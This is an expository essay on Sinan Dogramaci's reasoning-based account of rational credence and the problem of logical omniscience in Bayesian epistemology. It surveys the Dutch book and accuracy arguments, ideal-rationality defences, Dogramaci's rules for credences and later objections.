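# Dogramaci's "Rational Credence Through Reasoning" and the problem of logical omniscience

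## Why is it a problem to require certainty in every logical truth?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. Bayesian epistemology studies rational belief in terms of credences, and its central thesis, probabilism, is that rational credences always obey the laws of probability. These laws assign the value 1 to every logical truth. On the Bayesian view, then, a rational person is certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved and those too long for anyone to read. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, and the problem is that it seems a person can be rational without it.

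The worry goes back at least to 1967, when the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested demanding certainty only in truths that a person knows to be logical truths. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* (2018), Sinan Dogramaci goes further by rejecting probabilism. He holds that a credence is rational when, and because, any reasoning that led to it followed correct rules. He argues at greater length against the usual defences of omniscience in a companion paper, *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018).

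### From three axioms to omniscience

The laws of probability all follow from three axioms:

- **Logicality:** every logical truth has probability 1.
- **Non-negativity:** no proposition has a probability below 0.
- **Additivity:** if logic rules out that two propositions are both true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Logical omniscience requires certainty in every logical truth, and it requires never being less confident in a consequence than in what entails it. The first requirement is Logicality applied to credences. The second can be derived as follows. A proposition q and its negation exclude each other, and "q or not-q" is a logical truth, so Cr(q) and Cr(not-q) must sum to 1. Credences cannot be negative, so no credence can exceed 1. Now suppose that p entails q. Then p and not-q exclude each other, so the credence in "p or not-q" must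 be Cr(p) + Cr(not-q), which equals Cr(p) + 1 − Cr(q). This total cannot exceed 1, so Cr(p) cannot exceed Cr(q).

If rationality requires certainty in every logical truth, a rational person must give the same credence to any two propositions that entail each other. Dogramaci mentions the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma, three statements of set theory that are equivalent given the other standard axioms. Before anyone had proved the equivalence, a mathematician could surely have trusted one of them more than another without being irrational.

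The stock example is the trillionth digit of π. The definition of π settles what the digit is, so probabilism allows only a credence of 0 or 1 in the proposition that it is a 2. Yet 1/10 seems a reasonable credence for someone who has never looked the digit up. (Arithmetic is not strictly logic, but Dogramaci uses the word loosely for whatever a priori, formal reasoning can settle.) The digit is in fact a 2, as William Talbott (2005) found by searching online for his review of David Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place*. Talbott adds that no human being could rationally be confident of this without empirical evidence, such as reasons to trust a computer and the program running on it. Someone who lacks such evidence still has good evidence that the ten digits appear about equally often in π, which supports the credence of 1/10 that probabilism rules out.

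The problem arises for short formulas as well as trillion-digit calculations. Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth. The student understands the formula and grows more confident in it as each of the four rows of the table comes out true. It would be odd to call the student irrational for not being certain at the start, but Logicality requires that certainty.

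### Having support and using it

Dogramaci thinks that omniscience is a symptom of a more basic mistake about two meanings of "rational". Suppose someone reads a sound scientific study which found that coffee is healthy. The study gives the reader adequate support for a high credence that coffee is healthy, but the reader ignores it and becomes confident out of wishful thinking. The reader still has that support and has the credence it justifies, but does not hold the credence rationally. Epistemologists say that the reader has *propositional justification*, which is adequate support for an attitude whether or not one holds it, but lacks *doxastic justification*, which is holding the attitude on the right basis. A basis is the attitudes or evidence the person actually reasoned from.

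Dogramaci complains that Bayesians never distinguish doxastic from propositional justification, and calls this fault "conflated rationality". They state probabilism as a condition on the credences that a rational person has, which makes it a thesis about doxastic justification, and that thesis looks absurd. A nearby thesis about propositional justification says that everyone has *support* for credences that obey the laws of probability. This looks much less absurd, because nobody has to hold every attitude for which they have support.

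The word "never" is too strong, because Declan Smithies (2015) relies on the same distinction in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, which defends omniscience. Smithies imagines two people, Good and Bad, who believe the same theorem. Good has proved it and Bad is guessing. According to Smithies, both have justification for the belief, but only Good believes with justification. A Bayesian could add that probabilism is only a necessary condition on rational credence, so we shouldn't expect it to distinguish Good from Bad. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Dogramaci's main question, which is why certainty in every logical truth should be even a necessary condition on holding one's credences rationally.

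### Betting losses and accuracy

Bayesians have arguments for their answer, and the oldest is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable given a person's credences but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who has a credence of 0.51 in a proposition S and also in not-S. For this person, 51 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if S is true and for a bet that pays $1 if S is false. If a bookie sells the person both bets for $1.02, exactly one pays out, and the person loses two cents either way. Given the theorem's conditions on the bets, a Dutch book can be made against anyone whose credences violate the axioms, and against no one whose credences satisfy them. Bayesians conclude that it is irrational to violate the axioms.

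A single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for someone who violates Logicality. Someone with a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of π is a 2 should be willing to accept ten cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. The digit is a 2 in every possible circumstance, so the seller is guaranteed to lose ninety cents.

"Certain" means something different here, however. Anyone who can add can foresee the loss in the example with S, but foreseeing the loss in the case of π requires computing the digit or looking it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a sure loss has to be foreseeable, a person can violate the axioms without facing one, and that no mechanical procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a logical truth. The bookie could also have taken the other side of the bet and given the person a sure gain of ninety cents. Alan Hájek has used this symmetry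 to object to the whole argument, though he also found a reformulation that avoids the objection. Dogramaci accepts the published objections and sets the Dutch book argument aside. That may be too quick in the case of the incoherent bettor on S, since there is something wrong with paying $1.02 for a dollar. For the person who is unsure about π, the argument shows only that someone better informed could take their money, which is also true of anyone who is unsure about a horse race.

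More philosophers now rely on an argument from accuracy, which James Joyce put forward in 1998. It needs a way to measure how far a set of credences lies from the truth. A common choice is the Brier score, which counts each truth as 1 and each falsehood as 0, squares the difference between each credence and that number, and adds up the results. A lower score means greater accuracy. The person with credences of 0.51 in S and 0.51 in not-S scores 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whether S is true or false, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.5000 either way. In general, for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that obey the laws and are closer to the truth in every possible world. No credences that obey the laws have such a rival. Probabilism follows if it is irrational to hold credences when others are guaranteed to be more accurate. In the case of π, a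 credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 2 adds 0.81 to the score in every possible world, and certainty adds nothing.

Dogramaci accepts all of this except the premise about rationality. Everyone already knew that a person who believed every logical truth would have more accurate beliefs than the rest of us, but nobody concluded that it is rational to believe Fermat's Last Theorem without having seen or heard of a proof. There is no better reason to draw that conclusion about credences. Dogramaci admits that this is a short reply to an elaborate argument, but it has independent support. In *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, Corey Dethier points out that the mathematics works only if we exclude all worlds that violate classical logic. If we exclude them because they are impossible, we must also exclude worlds in which water is not H₂O, which are impossible too on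 the usual view. The argument would then make it irrational ever to have doubted the chemical composition of water. The two cases differ because finding out about water takes empirical evidence, but a concern for accuracy alone does not explain why that matters. Dethier thinks this shows that the accuracy argument needs a premise about evidence, not that the argument is refuted. But such a premise raises the question of what evidence a person has about the trillionth digit of π. Pettigrew, who has done as much as anyone to develop the argument, now reads it as support for a weaker norm that allows for logical ignorance.

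### Kelly, Cherry and the perfect thinker

Most Bayesians who worry about the problem say that omniscience is an ideal that human beings can only approach. Christensen, in his 2004 book, and Smithies defend this view most fully.

Christensen defends logical omniscience as a rational ideal against the objection that omniscience about everything would be an ideal too, yet nobody thinks rationality requires us to know all the facts. In Christensen's example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but she fails to put the two together and is not confident that she is in danger. Cherry shares the first belief but has no idea that Kelly is near a cub, and so has no view about Kelly's safety. Kelly's lapse is a failure of rationality, while Cherry merely lacks information, so we do treat ignorance of logical consequences differently from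 ignorance of facts. A thinker free of every lapse like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, and Christensen calls logical omniscience "the limiting case of one of the basic ingredients of good thinking".

There is a more formal way to reach the same result. Many people who resist requiring omniscience would still agree that one must accept whatever follows from one's beliefs by a single easy step. But logicians have proof systems in which every step is easy and a chain of steps leads to every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If each step is obligatory, a person who meets every obligation will accept all of these consequences.

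Smithies argues that logic is special because of where our justification for logical beliefs comes from. Our justification for empirical beliefs comes from experience, which can mislead us through no fault of our own. On his account, our justification for logical beliefs comes from the logical facts themselves, which are available to everyone, whether or not they have noticed them. An evil demon who fed us false experiences would leave us rational but mistaken, while one who made contradictions seem true to us would have damaged our rationality.

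Dogramaci replies that "ideal" can mean two things. In physics, an idealisation leaves out something, such as friction, to make the calculations easier. An epistemologist might likewise leave out the limits on memory and speed, but convenience is no reason to believe the absurd results. A defender of omniscience needs "ideal" to mean perfect, so that an ideally rational person obeys every norm of rationality without fail. Dogramaci sees no reason to think that such a person would have unlimited speed or memory, because "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. A being that ran through every possible proof would be an ideally fast calculator, much as someone might be an ideally relentless counter of jellybeans, but nobody is obliged to be either.

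Kelly clearly does something wrong, and Dogramaci explains what by drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Harman's 1986 book *Change in View* advises that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota's *In Defense of Clutter*, 2022). For example, someone who believes that birds fly would waste effort by concluding that birds fly or the moon is cheese. But Harman attached a condition that readers often forget. As Dogramaci formulates it, you are required to believe a proposition if you have an interest in it, or ought to, and it follows from what you know by a simple step or in a way that you recognise. If you have no interest in it, and ought to have none, you are not required to believe it, though you may be permitted to. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the step is simple. Fermat's Last Theorem is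 not simple, and most people have no interest in it. The condition therefore explains what Kelly does wrong without requiring anyone to be omniscient.

The same clause blocks the argument from easy steps, since nobody is obliged to take most of the steps. It also puts logic back on a par with perception. A pedestrian need not form every belief she could about the colours and shapes in view, but on a busy pavement it is irrational to ignore the ones that matter. Dogramaci is willing to grant Smithies that people may have propositional justification for every logical truth. But Smithies then moves from "we have justification to believe it" to "an ideally rational person will believe it", and Dogramaci thinks this mistakes a permission for a requirement.

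Defenders of the ideal have several replies, including one to the worry that it would clutter the mind. Harman advised against clutter because our cognitive resources are limited and we ought to use them wisely, as Balcerak Jackson and colleagues explain. A mind without limits would have no such reason to avoid it. Even for human beings, Harman (1984) held that the advice rules out only trivial explicit beliefs, and that implicit beliefs, however many, do not by themselves produce clutter. Most people have never thought about whether 4,117 is greater than 12, yet in a sense they already believe it is. If certainty in logical truths could be implicit in this way, an omniscient mind might not be cluttered.

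Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which we understand perfectly well although even Garry Kasparov cannot play it. Dogramaci objects that a chess player has to move, whereas a believer can decline to form an attitude. But a person who wonders about the trillionth digit of π and settles on a credence of 1/10 for each possibility has formed an attitude. Because the question interests them, they also cannot be excused on the grounds that the answer would clutter their mind. The remaining defence is that the answer does not follow from anything they know by a simple or recognised step, and what counts as simple depends on how much a thinker can compute. A defender of omniscience will say that this builds human weakness into the standard. Dogramaci holds that the standard for rationality never included computing power, and concedes that this claim rests only on our grasp of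 the concept, not on firmer premises.

Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, suggests that the two standards are not really rivals. Suppose Kerry has a library book due at six o'clock. She ought to return it by six. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because they rank the outcomes in the same way but hold different facts fixed. According to Carr, judgements of ideal and ordinary rationality also share one ranking of states of mind, but only the ordinary ones hold human limitations fixed. This answers the charge that talk of ideals changes the subject. It also gives Carr a reason to prefer the ideal standard as theory, because which limitations we hold fixed varies with convention and context. It doesn't matter that nobody can meet the ideal standard. Smithies notes that patients with the Capgras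 delusion cannot help believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, yet we still call the belief irrational.

Talbott objects that an ideal of this sort is useless because it gives no guidance about what credence to have about the digits of π, and cannot explain why most logicians of the early twentieth century were not irrational to be surprised by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. This objection would be decisive if approaching the ideal meant having credences numerically closer to those of an omniscient mind, but Smithies argues that it does not. Suppose people are given fifty theorems and fifty negations of theorems, all too complicated to tell apart. Someone who happened to guess well would have credences closer to the ideal ones than someone who put 0.5 on each, but would be less reasonable. Smithies therefore measures closeness to the ideal by the quality of the reasoning behind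 a credence. For human beings, at least, this is very nearly Dogramaci's position, and both need an account of which reasoning is good.

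## What makes a credence rational on Dogramaci's account?

Dogramaci models good reasoning with credences on reasoning with full beliefs in mathematics, which philosophers understand better. Lagrange's four-square theorem says that every natural number is the sum of four squares (23, for example, is 9 + 9 + 4 + 1). The theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, but nobody can rationally infer it directly from them. People can rationally believe it after working up to it in small steps, or after hearing it from someone trustworthy who has done so.

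Each small step follows a basic rule, which is a rule people follow directly rather than by following another rule. The best known is Modus Ponens, which permits you to believe q on the basis of rational beliefs that p and that if p then q. The permission is defeasible, so strong enough reasons against q cancel it, and it may then be better to give up p. Dogramaci cannot say how strong the reasons must be and suspects that nobody can. He compares these rules to the rules of grammar, which every speaker follows but few could state. Following a rule requires more than reaching the conclusion it permits, since a lucky guess could also reach it.

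Dogramaci's general thesis extends this picture to credences. A credence is rational if and only if, and because, the reasoning that led to it followed the correct rules for credences. Bayesians already have one such rule, conditionalization: when you learn some evidence, adopt as your new credence in a hypothesis your previous credence in it given that evidence. But Julia Staffel pointed out in *Can There Be Reasoning with Degrees of Belief?* (2013) that conditionalization is irrelevant when people reach a new credence from credences they already have, without learning anything, as they often do. John Broome made a similar complaint in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), the source of Dogramaci's title. "Bayesians owe us an account of the active reasoning process," Broome wrote, by which people can bring themselves to meet Bayesian requirements. The instruction "Obey the laws of probability!"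 doesn't provide that account, just as "Believe every theorem!" doesn't help a mathematician.

The rules only permit inferences, so a person can fail to draw a conclusion without breaking any of them. An inference is required only under Harman's condition about interest, and even then the person has to take only a single step from premises they already believe. The rules therefore don't require anyone to believe every theorem.

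The account also allows for forgetting, which standard Bayesianism does not. If a credence is rational because of how someone reached it, it can stay rational after they forget the premises, as long as they remember the conclusion. Suppose you believe something because Smith told you, and years later, after forgetting where the belief came from, you learn that Smith is a liar. Dogramaci follows Harman in holding that your belief is still justified. That is uncomfortable, since you now have evidence that would have undermined the belief if you had remembered its source. The alternative is to call nearly everyone irrational for failing to remember where all their beliefs came from.

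### Four rules for credences

Dogramaci's rules start from Hacking's 1967 paper, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which opens with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of probability would require the person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking weakened two of the axioms by adding the word "know". On his version, you must be certain of p if you *know* that p, and if you *know* that p and q exclude each other, your credence in "p or q" must be the sum of your credences in each. Hacking left the axiom of non-negativity unchanged, and Dogramaci regards it as largely a convention about how we measure credences.

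Hacking's conditions describe a state of mind and leave open how to reach it. Broome had a method for finding rules that fill this gap, though he applied it only to full beliefs and intentions: take a plausible requirement, and look for a way of reasoning that would enable someone to meet it. The method is not mechanical, so each candidate also has to seem right when we try it on examples. Dogramaci arrives at these rules, all of them defeasible:

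- R1: If you know that p (or, in a stricter version, if you grasp a proof of p), you may on that basis become certain of p.
- R2-a: If you know that p and q exclude each other, and you have rational credences of x in p and y in q, you may adopt a credence of x + y in "p or q".
- R2-b: If you know that p and q exclude each other, and you have a rational credence of z in "p or q", you may revise your credences in p and in q so that they add up to z.
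- R3: If your credence in p is x, your credence in q given p is y, and both are rational, you may adopt a credence of xy in "p and q".

Suppose exactly one person will get a job, and Smith and Jones each have a 1/3 chance of it. R2-a permits a credence of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 that one of them will get it. Now suppose a hint from the employer makes it rational to be only 1/2 confident that the job will go to Smith or Jones. R2-b permits lowering the two credences until they add up to 1/2, perhaps to 1/4 each. The rules don't specify how to divide the 1/2, or when to reason in one direction rather than the other.

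For R3, Dogramaci asks for the chance that the next car on a certain road will be a red BMW. If half the cars there are red and a sixth of the red cars are BMWs, the answer is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. We can also start from the BMWs. If they make up a quarter of the cars (it is a rich neighbourhood) and a third of them are red, the answer is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Among 120 cars there would be 60 red ones, 10 of them BMWs, and 30 BMWs, 10 of them red, and these are the same ten cars. Since the order makes no difference,

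Pr(red given BMW) × Pr(BMW) = Pr(BMW given red) × Pr(red).

This is a simple form of Bayes' theorem. Dogramaci therefore thinks that people should use the theorem only after deriving it from a more basic rule such as R3.

Hacking's remedy does not seem to work for conjunctions, because the product law has no obvious place for the word "know". Requiring everyone's credences to always obey the product law would also bring back the problem of logical omniscience. Dogramaci instead restricts the requirement to propositions that a person is, or ought to be, interested in.

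Dogramaci does not think that the list of rules is complete. Another likely rule is that when a person knows that exactly one of several alternatives is true, their credences in those alternatives should add up to 1. Mathematicians choose axioms for usefulness and elegance, so the axioms of probability may be a poor guide to how people reason. He expects to learn more from the working rules that teachers give to beginners.

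### Knowing a digit and proving it

Direct inference is a quick rule for moving from how common something is in a class to a credence about one member of it. About a tenth of the digits of π are 2s, so the rule gives a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit is a 2. Direct inference is fallible, and R1 lets a person who comes to know the digit replace the credence of 1/10 with certainty.

Anyone can now look the digit up. By November 2002 Yasumasa Kanada's team in Tokyo had computed more than 1.24 trillion decimal digits and checked them with a second formula, according to the team's statement in Data Science Parichay's *Pi Current Historic Research from the Super Computing Archives*. A later computation, which Yee and Kondo (2010), in *5 Trillion Digits of Pi*, announced with a table of sample digits, took 90 days on a desktop computer. The row of the table that ends at the trillionth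 decimal place ends in a 2. (Anyone who counts the initial 3 as the first digit should look one place earlier, where there is a 0.)

The two versions of R1 differ on how confident a reader of this table may be. The reader knows on good authority that the digit is a 2, so the "know" version permits certainty. But no human being has followed 90 days of machine arithmetic step by step. If grasping a proof requires doing so, the stricter version does not permit certainty, and the reader must instead have a very high credence based on testimony.

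Dogramaci slightly prefers the stricter version for a different reason. Some philosophers think that believing something is the same as being certain of it, and if they are right, "be certain of what you know" is trivial advice. He ultimately stays neutral, and adds that "proof" could have a broad sense in which you might prove that you have hands. Checking a reputable table might also count as proof in that sense.

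The digit example still seems to favour the stricter version. Tables contain misprints, and a reader who would stake a house against a penny on the last figure in a row is overconfident, even if we would ordinarily say that the reader knows the digit. Hacking's requirement does worse here than R1, because it makes this certainty compulsory. But the stricter version also has the awkward implication that no human is permitted to be certain of the digit Dogramaci uses to illustrate the rule.

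### Credences as beliefs about chance

Modus Ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Dogramaci wants the same to hold for his rules, but a credence of 1/3 isn't true or false. To solve this, he proposes that it is correct to attribute a credence to someone exactly when it is correct to attribute a corresponding belief about chance. For example, we naturally describe a juror with a low credence in the defendant's guilt as believing there is a low chance that the defendant is guilty.

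The relevant chance is evidential chance, which is how probable something is given a body of evidence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then, depending on the result, tosses either a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. We know the set-up but saw neither toss. The physical chance that the second toss came up heads is now 0 or 1, but the evidential chance is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 even if everyone had some other credence, or none.

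Beliefs about evidential chance can be true or false, so rules for credences can be valid. For example, if Smith and Jones each have a 1/3 chance of getting a job that only one person can get, there must be a 2/3 chance that one of them will get it. Dogramaci can now restate his thesis as the claim that you have a rational credence of n in p if and only if, and because, you reasoned by the correct rules that the chance of p is n. This is stricter than the first version, on which a credence that came from no reasoning would count as rational.

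Christensen and Keith Frankish, among others, have objected that views like this require too much of ordinary people, children and animals. A toddler or a dog may be fairly confident that dinner is coming without having any concept of chance. Dogramaci replies that his critics set too high a standard for having a concept, and that he would attribute the concept of chance to any creature that has credences. This removes the counterexamples, but it makes the link between credences and beliefs about chance less informative. If being fairly confident of dinner is enough for having the concept, the dog's belief about chance does little to explain its confidence.

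Another objection uses the kind of case that makes omniscience look absurd. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, develops an example from Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of a huge prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, is a 1 or a 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but has not worked it out, and her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. She also knows that her evidence settles what the digit is. She therefore thinks that the evidential chance is either 0 or 1, and does not believe that it is 0.5. (Amy could do better in a minute. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, so the power ends in 2 and the prime in 1. Having grasped this proof, she may be certain of the digit on either version of R1.)

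Lennertz answers that Amy *accepts* a chance of 0.5 for the purpose of deciding what to do, without believing that the chance is 0.5, much as people calculate with Newton's laws while believing Einstein's. If accepting a chance counts as having a credence, Dogramaci would have to widen his link, which covers only beliefs, to include acceptance. Lennertz tentatively leans towards the other possibility, that Amy merely acts as if she had a credence of 0.5. In that case, someone who knows that the digits of π are already settled does not have a credence of 1/10 about the trillionth digit, and Dogramaci loses his main counterexample to probabilism.

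Dogramaci could also say that evidential chance depends on what a person has worked out as well as on what the evidence entails. A mathematical truth could then have an evidential chance of 1/10, and evidential chance would itself break the laws of probability. In 2018 he was only inclined to think that credences *are* beliefs about chance, but Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) defend that view in *Belief about Probability*.

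### Slow reasoning and the Linda problem

The rules are meant to describe one kind of thinking, which some psychologists call Type 2. In the version of the theory Dogramaci uses, Type 1 thinking is unconscious, automatic, fast and fallible, while Type 2 thinking is conscious, active, slow and valid. Type 2 thinking is conscious in the sense that we know what we based a conclusion on. It is active because we direct it, though we cannot choose what it will conclude, and slow because it strains working memory. A fielder running to catch a ball solves a hard geometrical problem without this strain, while multiplying two numbers in one's head is simple but laborious. Critics of the theory doubt that these features always go together, but Dogramaci only needs some reasoning to have all four Type 2 features.

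Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem shows how the two types interact. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They unconsciously judge by how closely Linda resembles a type. R3 corrects the mistake. If the credence that she is a bank teller is 0.1, and the credence that she is a feminist given that she is a bank teller is 0.9, then the credence that she is both should be their product, 0.09. Changing the second credence could not raise the product above 0.1.

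A strict Bayesian must call the first answer irrational, and Dogramaci says that most psychologists take the same view. On his more lenient view, a quick judgement by resemblance can be rational until better reasoning overturns it, so a person who had considered the two propositions only separately could rationally hold both credences. But Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank the propositions, which means considering them together, and from then on people are required to reason in something like the way R3 describes. Insisting on the first answer after that would be irrational. This seems a fair way to distinguish a hasty impression from a stubborn one, which probabilism by itself cannot do because it counts both as irrational.

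### Can untrained people follow the rules?

Dogramaci thinks there is a strong case that everyone can follow his rules, though it may seem unlikely that many people have ever multiplied a credence by a conditional credence. He takes this case from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has argued that ordinary people reason well about probability when they can think in terms of frequencies. The red BMW is an invented example of this kind, in which a novice who cannot say what the chance is can still work out a sixth of a half. Hacking argued in a later book that nobody had our concept of probability before about 1660. Dogramaci disagrees, but he notes that someone who accepts this history can still accept his account by restricting the rules to people who have the concept.

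One of the studies Dogramaci cites is Zhu and Gigerenzer's *Children Can Solve Bayesian Problems* (2006), which tested pupils aged about nine to twelve at ordinary schools in Beijing. In one problem, 10% of the people in a village lie, 80% of the liars have red noses, and so do 10% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a villager with a red nose will lie is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. Other children read the same problem in what Zhu and Gigerenzer call natural frequencies. Of every 100 villagers, 10 lie, and 8 of these have red noses. Of the 90 who don't lie, 9 have red noses. So 8 of the 17 people with red noses are liars.

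In the first study, 45 children saw seven problems, all in natural frequencies. In the second, 90 children saw ten problems in natural frequencies and 30 saw them in probabilities. Only exact answers counted as correct. None of the children who saw probabilities solved a single problem. With natural frequencies, fourth graders solved 19% of the problems across the two studies, fifth graders 39% and sixth graders 53%. Adult students solved 76% with natural frequencies and about half with probabilities. Nearly a third of the sixth graders solved nothing even with natural frequencies, while others solved every problem.

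These results show that many children can reach the answer that Bayes' theorem gives, but they are weaker evidence that children follow R3. Zhu and Gigerenzer say the children succeed because natural frequencies do part of the computation. The child has to pick out the 8 and the 9, add them, and answer "8 out of 17", without multiplying a probability by a conditional probability. The children who needed to multiply scored zero, but unfamiliar notation may be part of the reason, because their schools had not yet taught them percentages. The adults who solved problems stated in probabilities are better evidence for something like R3, but they were university students, who can't be considered untrained. Dogramaci says only that people follow rules *like* his. He grants that it would take further argument to show that they follow the fully general rule, which also covers cases where there is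 no frequency to use.

Dogramaci's thesis is about what makes a credence rational, not how many people have rational credences, so he does not need to claim that many people can follow R3. If few can, then few have rational credences that depend on it. He strongly suspects that many can, since people who get the Linda problem wrong can see their mistake on reflection and do not simply take the examiner's word for it.

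### What is left of probabilism

Dogramaci rejects probabilism as a requirement on everyone's credences, but he is open to the claim that a creature that followed the rules relentlessly and flawlessly would end up with credences that obey the laws of probability. If we have propositional justification for whatever the rules would lead us to in this way, everyone has support for such credences, just as anyone who believes the Peano axioms may have support for Lagrange's theorem.

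This lets Dogramaci keep what he considers the best argument for Bayesianism, that it solves puzzles about evidence such as the ravens paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe ought to support it, which seems absurd. Bayesians can explain why the shoe offers so little support, and they have similar explanations of why surprising evidence and varied evidence are valuable. These explanations assume credences that obey the laws of probability. Dogramaci's rules permit people to have such credences, so he can adopt the explanations, provided people first do the reasoning.

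The claim about the relentless creature needs some care because there are infinitely many logical truths. A creature that proved them one at a time would never finish, and if it doubted any it had not yet reached, its credences would still break the laws. Dogramaci also uses "logic" loosely to include arithmetic. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could list leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, so a creature reasoning from such axioms would never prove every arithmetical truth.

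## Which objections does the account survive?

Most of the published objections relevant to Dogramaci's account address Ian Hacking's older requirements, which demand certainty only in what a person knows. Dogramaci kept the word "know" in his rules for certainty and for disjunctions, so an objection to Hacking may also apply to him. Some critics think limiting the requirements to what a person knows excuses too much, while others think any requirement to respect even obvious logic demands too much.

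### Unnoticed mistakes

Suppose someone is 60% confident that it is sunny and windy but only 50% confident that it is sunny. Anyone who understands "and" should see the mistake, but on Hacking's view the person is excused if they don't recognise the entailment. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that this view counts people as rational as long as they are unaware of their own incoherence. Skipper and Bjerring endorse the objection in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* and trace the problem to Hacking's decision to set no minimum for what a person must recognise about logic. He feared that any minimum would lead back to requiring omniscience, but without one his theory requires no logical competence at all.

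The companion paper to *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* offers a reply. Dogramaci notices that people could escape Hacking's requirements by refusing to believe, and so to know, whatever would trigger them. He therefore replaces "know" with "can know", meaning that the person is in a position to know. He also states requirements where the main paper states permissions. Suppose a person is considering p and q, can know that p is not true without q, and is less confident of q than of p. On the basis of that knowledge, the person must raise the credence in q or lower the credence in p until q is at least as probable as p. The person who is unsure about the weather can easily know that it is not sunny and windy without being sunny, and so cannot escape this requirement by refusing to believe that. Another requirement applies to sets of alternatives. A detective who can know that either the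 butler or the maid committed the murder, and not both, must have credences in the two that add up to 1.

These norms allow doubt about elementary logic when there is good reason for it. Some philosophers respond to the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false") by denying that "p or not-p" always holds. A person who rationally takes that response seriously is not in a position to know the disputed cases, and the norms do not require certainty in them.

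The account now depends on the notion of "can know", which Dogramaci admits has no obvious analysis. He assumes that people can know what follows by a simple step but cannot know a remote theorem without a proof. That is enough to answer Eells about the weather, but it leaves open how much logical skill the account demands in harder cases. Declan Smithies pointed out another difficulty. Dogramaci thinks he should be certain he has hands because he can know that he does. A handless brain in a vat with the same experiences cannot know that it has hands, yet its certainty seems no less rational. Dogramaci mentions that "can rationally believe" might work better than "can know", but does not develop the idea.

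Dogramaci himself objects that a rule proposed by Robbie Williams is too weak. The rule requires people to be certain of whatever holds in every world that is possible by their own lights. Dogramaci argues that nobody could break it, because if a student understands a proof and still doubts the theorem, we can always say that the theorem might be false by the student's own lights. Pettigrew, who defends a related view, replies that even if there is no proposition of which everybody must be certain, it does not follow that nobody must be certain of anything. He has proved (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times while teaching logic, and so has ruled out every world in which it is false. If a mental glitch left him with a credence of 0.5 in the formula, he would be breaking the rule.

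This is a good defence of Pettigrew's own view, on which a world stops being possible for people when their reasoning rules it out, whatever they later say. It defends Williams's view less well, because he ties possibility to what *might* be true for the person. Dogramaci's objection to Williams relied on the claim that, when interpreting people, we should never call someone irrational if we could credit them with one more possibility without any drawback.

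### Which norms come first?

Dogramaci distinguishes *static* norms, for how a person's attitudes should fit together at a time, from *dynamic* norms, for how to revise them by reasoning. He thinks the dynamic norms explain the static ones. Smithies asked why the static norms could not explain the dynamic ones instead. Perhaps the basic requirement is to have attitudes that fit together, and the dynamic norms are only requirements to reason in some way that achieves this.

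Dogramaci answers that a person could satisfy a static norm through bizarre reasoning. Suppose someone believes p, can see that q follows, and stops disbelieving q because of a horoscope. The person satisfies the static norm, which forbids only believing p while disbelieving q. The dynamic norm requires inferring q from p, or giving up p for a good reason, and the person has done neither. He argues that because the dynamic norms are more specific, they entail the static norms but are not entailed by them.

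This is a good reason to think that static norms are not enough, but it is less clear that the dynamic norms entail the static ones as Dogramaci words them. His static norms for credences apply to propositions a person *has considered*, and his dynamic norms to propositions the person *is considering*. Someone who considered p and q last year, and has since lost confidence in q without thinking about p, can break a static norm without breaking a dynamic one. This difference in tense matters when there are many propositions.

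### Fifty obvious steps

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, agree that rational people must respect obvious entailments. They show that if one set of credences respects every obvious entailment, it must also respect some that are far from obvious. Suppose each statement in a chain of 51 obviously entails the next, and a person has a credence of 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the last. The person's credence falls by 0.5 over 50 steps, so it must fall by at least 0.01 at one or more of them. At any such step, the person is less confident of an obvious consequence than of the statement that entails it. To respect all 50 entailments and keep a credence of 0.9 in the first statement, the person would need a credence of at least 0.9 in the last, however hard it is to see the connection between the two.

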